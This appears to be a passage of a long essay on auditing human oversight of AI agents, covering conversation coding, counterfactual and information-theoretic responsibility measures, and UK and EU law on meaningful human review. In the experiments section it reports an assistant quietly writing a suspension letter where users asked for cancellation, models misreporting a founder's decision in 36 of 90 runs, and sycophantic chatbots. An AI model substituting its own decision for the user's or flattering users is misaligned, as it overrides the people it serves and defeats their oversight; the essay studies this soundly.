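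The label for human agency has five levels, from the AI handling the task alone to complete human involvement. Of the conversations that received a label, 72% were labeled "human leads, AI assists", and 18.2% were at the two levels where the AI needed little or no human input. Those two levels were most common for making presentations (58.7%) and converting documents (53.3%), and rare for personal medical guidance (4.9%). Almost every kind of task had conversations at all five levels, so the task alone did not determine how much people handed over.

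The 72% is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on an unusual definition of leading. The classifier's instructions define this level as one where the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A person can supply a lot of input without deciding much. Someone who asks about a rash may answer a dozen questions about when it appeared and whether it itches, then accept the chatbot's advice without questioning it, and the conversation could easily count as human-led.

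A label for a whole conversation also can't show which decisions the person led. Farid shaped the decision about the sign-language class and may have ratified the other four cancellations. "Human leads" would hide the four he may have only ratified, while a label lower on the scale would hide that he shaped one. A single label also leaves out the order of events, so somebody who argues over the plan for 20 minutes and then approves everything might get the same label as somebody who accepts the plan and then argues about the wording of an email.

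The study also classifies the main way each user treated the AI's output, which may be more useful for oversight. Users reworked the output in 60% of consequential tasks, such as a careful email to a client, but in only 52% of high-stakes tasks, such as a contract or a regulatory filing. In the high-stakes tasks, the share of users who mainly asked for explanations rose to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that this could mean weaker oversight where it matters most. It could also mean stronger oversight, because a person who asks careful questions about a contract and then leaves it unchanged may have made an informed decision to accept it. Telling which interpretation is right would require reading the conversations.

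There is also little evidence that the labels are accurate. The researchers tested each classification on ten public conversations. The model at first agreed with them 56% of the time, and they rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because they used the same conversations to revise the instructions, we can't infer how well the model would do on new ones. The data also exclude Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products, so the 72% is not direct evidence about people who approve an agent's actions.

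### The unit changes the answer

The X-ray experiments in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* are closer to the problem, because a scientist and a team of agents made decisions about real equipment. Over three sessions and more than 50 hours, they mapped how tiny rods had arranged themselves in a film. A lead agent relayed the scientist's aims to agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew the charts.

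Afterwards, language models extracted ideas, decisions, findings and corrections from all the messages. They linked each decision to the ideas and findings behind it, and kept a link only if two of three separate checks supported it. The following figures describe the scientist's part in the third experiment.

| What is counted | The scientist's share |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | Under 1% |
| Messages | 17% |
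| Ideas | 21% |
| Decisions | 35% |
| First decisions on ideas that somebody else had proposed | 51% |
| Messages whose main purpose was to put forward an idea | 58% |

A reader could pick one row to argue that the agents ran the experiment and another to argue that the scientist did. The two rows about ideas seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. The lead agent wrote only 42 messages that were mainly about an idea, but it proposed 283 ideas, most of them in messages about something else. The scientist tended to send short messages with one idea in each.

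For an audit of oversight, I would choose the row for decisions on other participants' ideas, because that is where ratifying can happen. But even this row doesn't separate a considered "yes" from a quick one.

Unlike plain counts, the links show how often ideas led to changes in the code. Depending on the experiment, the pipeline traced 48 to 61% of the scientist's ideas to a code change, compared with 36 to 45% of the lead agent's and 25 to 30% of the other agents'. The scientist had fewer ideas, but by this measure they had more effect on average.

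A total also hides the differences between corrections. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on the chart that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and one of the agents found and fixed the fault in the code. This correction is excellent evidence that a person was examining the work, but in the totals it is one of 143, some of which concerned typos.

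### Whether coders agree

The accuracy of a count depends on the coding behind it. Kim and colleagues report that one of them checked samples of CoTrace's output and found 92 to 97% of the items correct. The check covered only items CoTrace had extracted, so it doesn't show how many requirements the software missed. The mistakes in labelling influence also matter to an auditor, because six of the nine credited the wrong party. For example, some credited the user with the shaping when the user had given only a broad goal and the model had worked out the details.

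The results also depended on which model labelled the conversations. Replacing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet to label influence produced a similar ranking of the conversations by how much the user had shaped them (a rank correlation of 0.84). But Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, traced 77% of the requirements it found to the assistant, while GPT-5.2 traced 37% of those it found to the assistant. An organisation that used the small model to save money could reach the opposite conclusion about whether the user or the assistant led the work.

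The X-ray study tests agreement more thoroughly. Two people and two OpenAI models judged whether each of the same 51 ideas, decisions, findings and corrections involved "synthesis", meaning interpretation or judgement, or was only routine coordination. The two people agreed on 69% of the items, and the two models on 98%.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If two coders both put most items in the same category, they will often match even if neither of them reads anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

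κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

One person labeled 65% of the items "synthesis", and the other labeled 49%. By chance, both would choose "synthesis" for 0.65 × 0.49 = 32% of the items and the other category for 0.35 × 0.51 = 18%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is about 0.50. Kappa is then (0.69 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.38, which matches the published figure. By the usual convention, this is only "fair" agreement.

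The two models agreed on 98% of the items, with a kappa of 0.85. Kappa corrects for chance, and the models would have agreed on about 87% of the items by chance because they called nearly everything synthesis (47 and 48 of the 51 items, judging from the published figures). A kappa of 0.85 still counts as almost perfect agreement. But the models agreed with the people on only 55 to 73% of the items, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.27.

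These disagreements were systematic. The percentages imply that the model that used "synthesis" more often applied it to every item that either person did, and to 15 more items than one person and 23 more than the other. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams* has a convincing explanation. The written instructions told coders to use the label whenever an item contained any interpretation. The models did so, but the people tended to use it only when interpretation made up most of the item.

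So the models followed the instructions better, and their agreement shows that they read the rule in the same way, but not that the rule picks out what an auditor cares about. If the question is which messages consisted mainly of judgement, the two people may be closer to the truth and the models may be making the same mistake. Models trained on similar texts, as two from the same company probably were, can also share mistakes that comparing them wouldn't reveal. The study presents its comparisons as a test of whether the findings depend on who does the coding, not as validation against a known truth.

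Agreement was higher on more concrete questions. One person agreed with the pipeline 83% of the time (a kappa of 0.65) on whether an event concerned the running of the system or the science. Agreement was lower on the main purpose of a message, which is central to oversight. The two people who sorted 60 messages by purpose had a kappa of 0.47, and most of the disagreements in the test were between neighbouring categories such as "idea" and "decision". The sample deliberately included 17 hard cases, but if careful readers can't reliably tell a proposal from a decision, a total of each should come with a wide margin of error.

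### What a code leaves behind

Conversation analysts have a deeper objection, which is that a code attaches to a single turn, but what a turn does depends on where it comes. "Yes" after a permission prompt allows an action, "yes" after a report may mean only that the person is still reading, and "yes" followed by silence and a new question may be the start of a refusal. A coder who puts all three in a column headed "accept" loses the evidence that distinguished them. Beach, who examined a civil court hearing turn by turn, adds that researchers rely on their own ways of making sense of talk when they code it, so the codes can record the researchers' understanding of an event instead of the participants'.

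This objection applies to CoTrace, which looks for influence only in earlier turns whose meaning is similar enough to the turn where a requirement appeared. Suppose Ruth had answered her agent's plan with "why two?", and the agent had replied with a new rule that no customer with a current warranty may be deleted. A conversation analyst would look first at Ruth's question, because the rule answers it. CoTrace might drop the question before any model assessed it, because two short words have little in common with a sentence about warranties.

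In *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, Reeves (2022) warns his fellow ethnomethodologists and conversation analysts that they may not be able to have a useful exchange with AI researchers, because the two groups have incompatible ideas of what social life is. AI researchers give an ordinary word such as "learning" or "recognition" a technical meaning, then slip back into using the everyday meaning. Reeves also expects them to borrow conversation analysis as just another method, without adopting the reasoning behind it.

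He doesn't argue against coding as such, though he takes incommensurability from a paper by Wieder (1993) about attempts to quantify conversation analysis. But his warning applies well to the word "influence", which in CoTrace means a score from 0 to 5 that a model gives to a pair of texts. A manager who reads that an employee had "56% influence" will probably think the employee made more than half the difference to the outcome, which nobody has measured.

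Some conversation analysts accept coding. Stivers (2015), in the subtitle of *Coding social interaction*, asked whether it was a heretical approach in their field. Stivers and Rossi (2025), in *Finding codability*, describe it as increasingly attractive because it can show that a finding is robust, test how talk relates to things outside it, and reach more readers. They require the codes to follow what the participants themselves treat as important. Clayman and Heritage (2025), in *Coding Social Interaction*, discuss both procedures for coding and its pitfalls.

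They answer the objection by doing the sequential analysis before the counting. Toerien's team did this when they coded 623 decision points in neurology consultations. *Generating the perception of choice*, a study of how doctors list options, also began with a close analysis of recorded consultations. After each consultation, the researchers had asked the doctor whether they had given the patient a choice and the patient whether they had received one, so they could compare what happened in the talk with what each person thought had happened. Kim and colleagues similarly asked the ten students how far they agreed with CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. The average ratings were above 4 out of 5, though the students had the analysis in front of them when they gave the ratings.

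An auditor of agents could similarly examine the proposal, the reply and the agent's next action together, and record whether the reply picked out a detail of the proposal, whether it changed anything, and whether the next action respected the change. If Farid asked to keep the sign-language class and the agent cancelled it anyway, the auditor would record an attempt to shape the decision that had no effect. This is slower than labelling messages one at a time, but 623 decision points is already more than most audits would need.

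Codes like these still can't distinguish Anneke's approval from Tom's in a single session, because the two logs are the same. They might over a few hundred sessions, because some of the agent's figures would be wrong, and Anneke would refuse those requests while Tom approved them. But the auditor would have to know which figures were wrong to see the difference, and the logs don't mark them.

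## The view that only an experiment shows influence

Saying that Farid's agent influenced him means that he would have decided differently if it had proposed something else. His log shows what happened after the agent proposed cancelling five classes, but not what would have happened if it had proposed merging them. A CoTrace score can't show this either, because a model works out the score from messages that were actually sent. On this view, the way to find out is to vary the proposal and compare the results.

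### Measuring influence

Let A stand for cancelling the classes and B for merging them. The AI's counterfactual influence is

I(AI) = P(A | AI proposes A) − P(A | AI proposes B),

where each P is the chance that the classes end up cancelled. Suppose 90 out of 100 college managers cancel when the agent proposes cancelling, and 30 out of 100 cancel when it proposes merging. The agent's influence is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. It would be 0 if the proposal made no difference and 1 if managers always did what the agent proposed.

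The matching quantity for the person is

I(human) = P(A | person favours A) − P(A | person favours B),

with the agent's proposals kept the same. An experimenter can't give people a wish, but can tell half of the managers that the students need the classes for work and the other half that they don't. If the result is near 0, the managers' wishes hardly affected what happened to the classes.

The experiment has to assign proposals to people at random. In ordinary logs, an agent probably proposes cancelling more often to people who have hinted that they want to cancel. Anyone who compared those logs would credit the agent with choices that many of these people would have made anyway.

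### How much the AI's advice leaves open

Information theory offers another way to measure the person's part. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how uncertain the outcome remains once somebody knows what the AI system did. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain. If Z is the final action and Y is the system's recommendation, the person's responsibility is

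Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains when Y is known. The general formula also takes account of what the system sensed and inferred. A score of 0 means that the system's output completely determined the action, and a score of 1 means that the action was independent of that output.

Suppose an agent reviews hundreds of small classes and recommends cancelling half of them. The table gives both measures for a manager who follows the two kinds of recommendation equally often.

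| How often the manager follows the agent | Agent's counterfactual influence | Manager's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

In the 90% row, H(Z) is 1 and H(Z | Y) is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47. So a manager who follows nine recommendations in ten still gets almost half of the possible score.

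The name "responsibility" overstates what this quantity measures. A manager who ignored the agent and tossed a coin for each class would be in the top row, with a perfect score, because the formula scores random choices the same way as considered ones. The score can also be badly misleading for permission prompts. If an auditor codes every prompt as "the agent asked to act", Y never varies, so knowing it removes no uncertainty. Someone who approved 97% of prompts without reading them would then score 1. To avoid this, the auditor has to record what the agent recommended, and the recommendations have to differ between prompts.

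Douer and Meyer also assume that people's behaviour stays stable over time, which approval fatigue would violate. Their main example is an operator who has the final say over every target that a weapon system selects. They calculated that if the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator in telling targets from other objects, and both weigh mistakes the same way, a rational operator's responsibility falls below 20%. An operator can therefore have the final say and still have little influence. But a rational operator whose priorities differed greatly from the system's would rely on it less, and their responsibility could be 40 to 50% even with a system three times as sensitive as they are.

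### The substituted letter

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) provides experimental evidence. In the paper's third study, 360 Americans each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending the startup to other investors, then sent it. Later in the story, a leading investor withdrew $6,000. All 360 participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

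The assistant wrote that letter for 60 randomly chosen participants and, for another 60, a letter that only suspended the investment. Nothing drew attention to the change. Participants could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back.

| What participants sent | Assistant wrote a cancellation | Assistant wrote a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation letter | 53 | 7 |
| Suspension letter | 0 | 45 |
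| Nothing | 7 | 8 |

The share of participants who sent a faithful cancellation letter fell from 88.3% to 11.7%. If A is sending a suspension letter, the assistant's influence was 45/60 − 0/60 = 0.75. But the share who sent either kind of letter barely changed, from 88.3% to 86.7%, because 46 fewer participants sent cancellations and 45 more sent suspensions. This completion rate therefore did not show the effect, and neither would a record containing only "approved and sent".

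In other versions, the assistant questioned the decision, openly resisted it, or asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view. Only 47 to 61% of participants in these versions sent a letter, but every letter they sent cancelled the investment. Someone monitoring completion rates would have investigated these versions and approved the one in which the assistant replaced the participant's decision.

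Asking the participants would not have helped much either. Those who received the substituted letter rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57 on average on a seven-point scale, while those whose assistant had obeyed rated it at 2.52.

The figure of 0.75 doesn't show that 45 people sent a letter without reading it. Afterwards, 34 of them said they intended to suspend the investment and 11 to cancel it. Some of the 34 may have read the letter and preferred it, which would be informed acceptance. Even among the participants whose assistant obeyed, 26 of 60 later said they favoured suspension. Yang asked about their intentions only after the letters had gone, so nobody can tell who changed their mind before sending. Influence differs from ratifying, because a proposal can also influence someone who examines it and finds it convincing.

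The participants had no money at stake and couldn't edit the letter, and the research team had scripted the assistant. But real models do make such substitutions. In another of Yang's tests, six models helped a simulated founder who decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model's email said the stock-market listing was only paused or delayed.

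The experiment supports this view less than it may seem to, because a full-text log would also have exposed the substitution by showing an instruction to cancel followed by a letter that suspends. The experiment was still needed to find out how many people would send such a letter. But it can't measure the participants' influence, because they all gave the same instruction.

### An agreeable adviser

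Transcripts would probably mislead a reader more in the experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Sycophancy is chatbots' tendency to flatter users and support what they already think. Many people fear that it pushes users further in the direction they were leaning.

The 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 economic decisions, such as how to divide $1,000 between savings and shares. They first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The option the chatbot supported therefore depended on the participant's leaning, and the experiment varied how strongly the chatbot supported it. Because the experiment didn't randomly choose which option the AI proposed, the results don't fit directly into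 the formula for counterfactual influence.

On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, as did 77% of those the more sycophantic one raised. Yet the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, measured by the spread of choices among people who decided alone. Conversations with the ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about as wide as it was without any conversation.

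Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of the ordinary chatbot, assuming it was sycophantic. About 82% expected it to push people apart. They had read a description of the experiment but not the conversations, though a reader who saw a chatbot agree with people thousands of times could easily draw the same wrong conclusion. The comparison with people who decided alone revealed the direction of the effect.

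Some features of the conversations still predicted how much the gap narrowed. Among participants with the ordinary chatbot, it narrowed less when more of the chatbot's considerations supported the participant's leaning, and when the chatbot agreed or flattered more. It narrowed more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. The number of questions the chatbot asked did not predict the narrowing. Neither did the length of the conversation, although all the conversations were short, mostly about three minutes.

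This suggests that what an AI said gives an auditor better evidence of influence than how long somebody spent talking to it. But these are correlations. A stubborn participant might both draw more agreement from the chatbot and move less, without the agreement explaining the lack of movement. Conlon and Schwardmann partly dealt with this by rating the chatbots' first replies to standard opening messages, since no participant had affected those replies. Tasks with more supportive first replies also showed less convergence.

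A transcript may therefore help rank conversations by their likely effect, but it can't supply the missing comparison. The analysis also depended on knowing each participant's leaning before the conversation. Tom's log doesn't record his, and by the time he sees a permission prompt he has already read the agent's proposal.

### From an average to one decision

An experiment shows what happens across many people, whereas an audit may concern one approval. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, make a similar distinction between the general claim that smoking causes cancer and the particular claim that Joe's smoking caused his. The general claim supports the particular one but doesn't prove it.

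The invented figures for the college managers show how much an experiment helps. Out of 100 managers, 90 would cancel if the agent proposed cancelling, and 30 would cancel if it proposed merging. Between 20 and 30 managers must therefore be people who would cancel either way, so the proposal makes the difference for between 60 and 70 of the 90. If Farid is one of the 90 and nothing else is known about him, the chance that the proposal made the difference for him is between 67% and 78%. A larger sample of managers would not remove the uncertainty, because it would not show whether Farid would have cancelled anyway.

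Occasionally, the average is enough to explain individual cases. Nobody in Yang's experiment sent a suspension letter when the assistant had written a cancellation, so it is reasonable to conclude that all 45 people who sent a suspension letter did so because the assistant had written one.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that nobody can compute their average measure for a single past event, and suggest two others. Both start from the probabilities that an ideally rational person would have assigned to the possible situations, using everything known at the time. The first compares these ideal probabilities with those the person would have reached from the system's information alone and from their own information alone. The closer the ideal probabilities are to those based on the system's information, the smaller the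 person's share of responsibility. The second rates how reasonable the chosen action was compared with the best one available.

These measures could help an inquiry decide whether Farid's approval was sensible, if someone could reconstruct what he knew. They would not show whether he thought about the proposal, because a sensible approval would get the same scores even if he had never read it.

### When either party would have been enough

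Suppose Farid arrives determined to cancel the small classes because his colleagues have agreed on it, and he would order this whatever the agent proposed. If he had arrived without a view, he would have accepted any proposal. The agent proposes cancelling, and he says yes. There are four possible situations.

| Farid arrives determined to cancel | Agent proposes cancelling | Classes cancelled |
|---|---|---|
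| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

The top row shows what happened. If only the agent's proposal had been different, Farid would still have cancelled the classes, so the agent's influence in this situation is 1 − 1 = 0. If only Farid's intention had been different, he would have accepted the agent's proposal to cancel them, so his influence is also 0. Yet the classes would have continued if both had been different. The simple test gives each an influence of 0 because the other was sufficient to cause the cancellation.

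Lagnado and colleagues describe a real case in which three police marksmen shot a man during a siege in London. The post-mortem found three wounds, each capable of killing him. He would still have died if any one of the shots had not been fired, so the simple test implies that none of them caused his death. One attempted solution is to describe the outcome more precisely, since with one shot fewer he would have died in a slightly different way. Lagnado and colleagues reply that such details often don't matter to the question. Some details might matter in Farid's case. If the agent chose the date the classes ended, it could have influenced the date without influencing the cancellation, so an auditor should treat the date and the cancellation as two decisions.

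Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a more general solution. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the party in question. If the smallest such number is N, the party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1).

N is 1 for Farid because the outcome would have depended on him alone if the agent had not proposed cancelling. N is also 1 for the agent, since the outcome would have depended on it alone if Farid had arrived without a view. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

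These degrees are not shares of a whole, even though Farid's and the agent's happen to add up to 1. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1, and the total would be 6. Reporting that Farid had "50% responsibility" would wrongly suggest that he held half of a fixed total.

An experiment can detect the problem if it varies both the managers' intentions and the agent's proposals. The classes would then go ahead in only one of the four groups. If the experimenter varied only the proposals, and half of the managers were already determined to cancel, the agent's influence would average 0.5, although it would be 0 for those managers and 1 for the rest.

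The order of events also matters, and a log can be more useful than an experiment for establishing it. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but his degree of responsibility is 0 because his rock never hit it. Similarly, if Farid had begun by typing "cancel every class with fewer than six students", the agent's later proposal would only have repeated his decision, and anyone reading the log could see that. They could not see it if he had kept his intention to himself.

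### Agreeing for good reasons

A person can also have no measurable influence because the AI system is right. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy. When a sensor there signals that a milk container is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and signals that a full container is empty.

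Since 99.975% of the alerts are correct, an operator should usually obey one even when they suspect a false alarm. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was full about 90% of the time. If so, when an alert sounds and the operator believes the container is full, it is still empty 99.8% of the time. Checking takes 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full container costs about 5,040. The expected cost of checking is therefore about 748 shekels, compared with 11 for obeying the alert. The best policy is always to obey, which gives the operator a responsibility of 0.

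In a case described by Douer and colleagues, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. Most of the operator's colleagues disagreed with the formula. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. A control-room operator thought the responsibility was low. The researchers asked only one person in each job, but their disagreement with the formula is easy to understand, because they were judging a single accident and the formula describes a policy.

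A score of 0 may be fair to the dairy operator, who had no good way to improve on the sensor, but it is much less informative about someone who could have caught a mistake. If one in a hundred of the agent's figures were wrong, Anneke's single refusal would barely change the average, although it might save hundreds of customer records. To distinguish her from Tom in a reasonable number of sessions, an experimenter would have to make the agent wrong more often, for example by placing known faults in its proposals.

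## The view that authority and the power to intervene are what count

The shift supervisor at the Israeli dairy held the operator fully responsible for the ruined milk, although obeying alerts was the best policy. The supervisor may have thought that preventing such accidents was the operator's job, and that the operator could have gone to look at the container. Much of the law treats approvals in a similar way. On this view, who first thought of an action matters much less than whether a competent person had the standing, information and time to change the outcome.

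This view makes the most sense from the perspective of the people a decision affects. The customers whose refund records disappeared in Tom's deletion gain nothing from learning whether the idea came from the agent, Tom or a staff meeting. They want to know why nobody stopped it. The view also gives reviewers credit for work that wouldn't show up in a count of contributions. A reviewer who reads twenty sound proposals and approves them all has done the job properly without adding anything.

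Tom had deontic authority, meaning the right to refuse, but he didn't know that the shop still owed some customers money. Regulators and courts have had to decide whether a right to refuse is enough.

### What data protection law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, as the refusal of a loan might. Organisations can still make such decisions in a few cases, for example with the person's explicit consent, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene. Human review therefore helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a duty in its own right, as LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) sets out for UK law.

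If any click by a human took a decision outside Article 22, an employer could avoid the rule by paying somebody to click. Regulators have tried to prevent this. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised its own guidance and that of the EU's data protection board. Under that guidance, reviewers have to weigh up a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

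According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone isn't enough, because reviewers of a very accurate system should agree with it most of the time. Reviewers also need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding it.

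In the *SCHUFA* case, which concerned a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. The decision can therefore come before any human sees the score, and a bank employee who then formally refuses the loan may be too late to make it a human decision.

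The UK has since put the regulators' test into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. Its provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

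The Act also changed the legal consequences of rubber-stamping. It generally permits solely automated decisions with significant effects, most of which the old rule prohibited, as long as the organisation tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data. An employer whose managers approve everything unread may therefore be acting lawfully if it provides these safeguards, but it probably won't have provided them if it believes that its managers are making the decisions.

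The intelligence services have a much weaker standard. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A permission prompt would provide that opportunity even if the officer never read it.

### Hiring managers and low scores

Recruitment is the clearest example of how the ordinary UK test works. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their software only supported hiring managers' decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice employers were using the software to make solely automated decisions.

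In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button each time.

The ICO's test distinguishes people who can exercise real influence and have the authority, discretion and competence to change the decision from people who apply the system's result without meaningful consideration. The manager arguably fits both descriptions, since nothing stopped them from reading the red candidates' answers properly. The ICO still treats the rejections as automated, so authority doesn't count as meaningful involvement unless the person uses it. It also applies the test to each candidate, so a manager can be meaningfully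 involved in one decision and merely approve the system's result in another.

The ICO doesn't count the work of people who design or configure the scoring, because they do it long before anyone decides on a particular candidate. Ruth's standing rule would probably fail this test too if it were her only contribution, even though it protected customers with open refunds far better than Tom's click did.

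These conclusions come from draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March 2026 and consulted on until 29 May. The ICO plans to use the guidance in developing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025)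 reprints the text of Article 14.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. As Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

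As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a date of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It cites delays in preparing technical standards. Systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that buys a hiring tool in 2026 could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 14.

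### A necessary link and a corrective role

Baum and Laux explain why a person can be essential to a process without overseeing it. They distinguish two roles that people often confuse when they talk about a "human in the loop". A person is a necessary link if the process can't produce a decision without them. A person has a corrective role if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

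An established scale of automation places two arrangements on neighbouring steps. In the first, the computer acts if a human approves. In the second, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between the two. If the human falls asleep, the computer acts only in the second.

Tom was a necessary link because the command could not run until he clicked. That didn't depend on what he knew, whether he read the command, or whether he would ever have refused one. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the work and intervene in order to reduce risks substantially. Under that definition, a company could have a person respond to every prompt and still have no overseer.

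Corrective roles differ in when a person can act. An experienced user who lets Claude Code run and interrupts it can change the decision in progress. When Anneke examined Tom's command the next morning, she could change how the agent handled future deletions but not prevent that one. Ruth set a limit in advance on what her agent could do. Baum and Laux count advance limits as a corrective role if the person can revise them after seeing how the system behaves, and they expect such limits to stay workable when agents act too quickly for anyone to watch. The ICO gives less credit to advance work because it wants to know whether somebody considered a particular candidate. An auditor could reasonably accept Ruth's rule as control over her agent and still ask who examined today's deletion.

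Someone in a corrective role may watch a sound decision go through and do nothing. They made no difference to that decision, but Baum and Laux still regard this as a large part of oversight because the person would have stopped a bad one. Anneke's careful approval has the same value, although she gave it in response to a prompt.

Ruth held both positions, which Baum and Laux consider risky. A person whose approval keeps the work moving is part of it and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review patterns across many decisions, or designing the system to show people where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

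### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight as effective if it helps to reduce risk. They argue that the overseer must meet four conditions.

- Causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores their objections by default.
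- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Their knowledge needn't be perfect.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and follow it through. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job itself undermines this condition.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

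Tom had causal power, because his refusal would have stopped the deletion. He lacked epistemic access, even though he could have asked the agent which customers it was going to delete. If he had already approved a hundred harmless commands that morning, his self-control was doubtful too.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that people who meet the first three conditions are morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Taken literally, this might excuse Tom, since he didn't know about the refunds. But most people would probably blame him for not checking, and the equation is consistent with that only if knowing that he ought to check counts as knowing enough.

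Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, develop these ideas for whole organisations. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and several of the same researchers worked on it. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign particular people to it and train them. Anneke's inspection the next morning would not count as oversight if she had done it only out of curiosity.

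The framework also separates the people who do a task with an AI system from those who oversee how the task is done. In one example, radiologists who use an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans are doing the task, while a senior radiologist who audits their diagnoses and a safety officer who monitors the tool's accuracy are overseeing it. By this standard, Tom was doing the task and nobody was overseeing it. The boundary isn't always clear, though, because Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report for one patient as real-time oversight.

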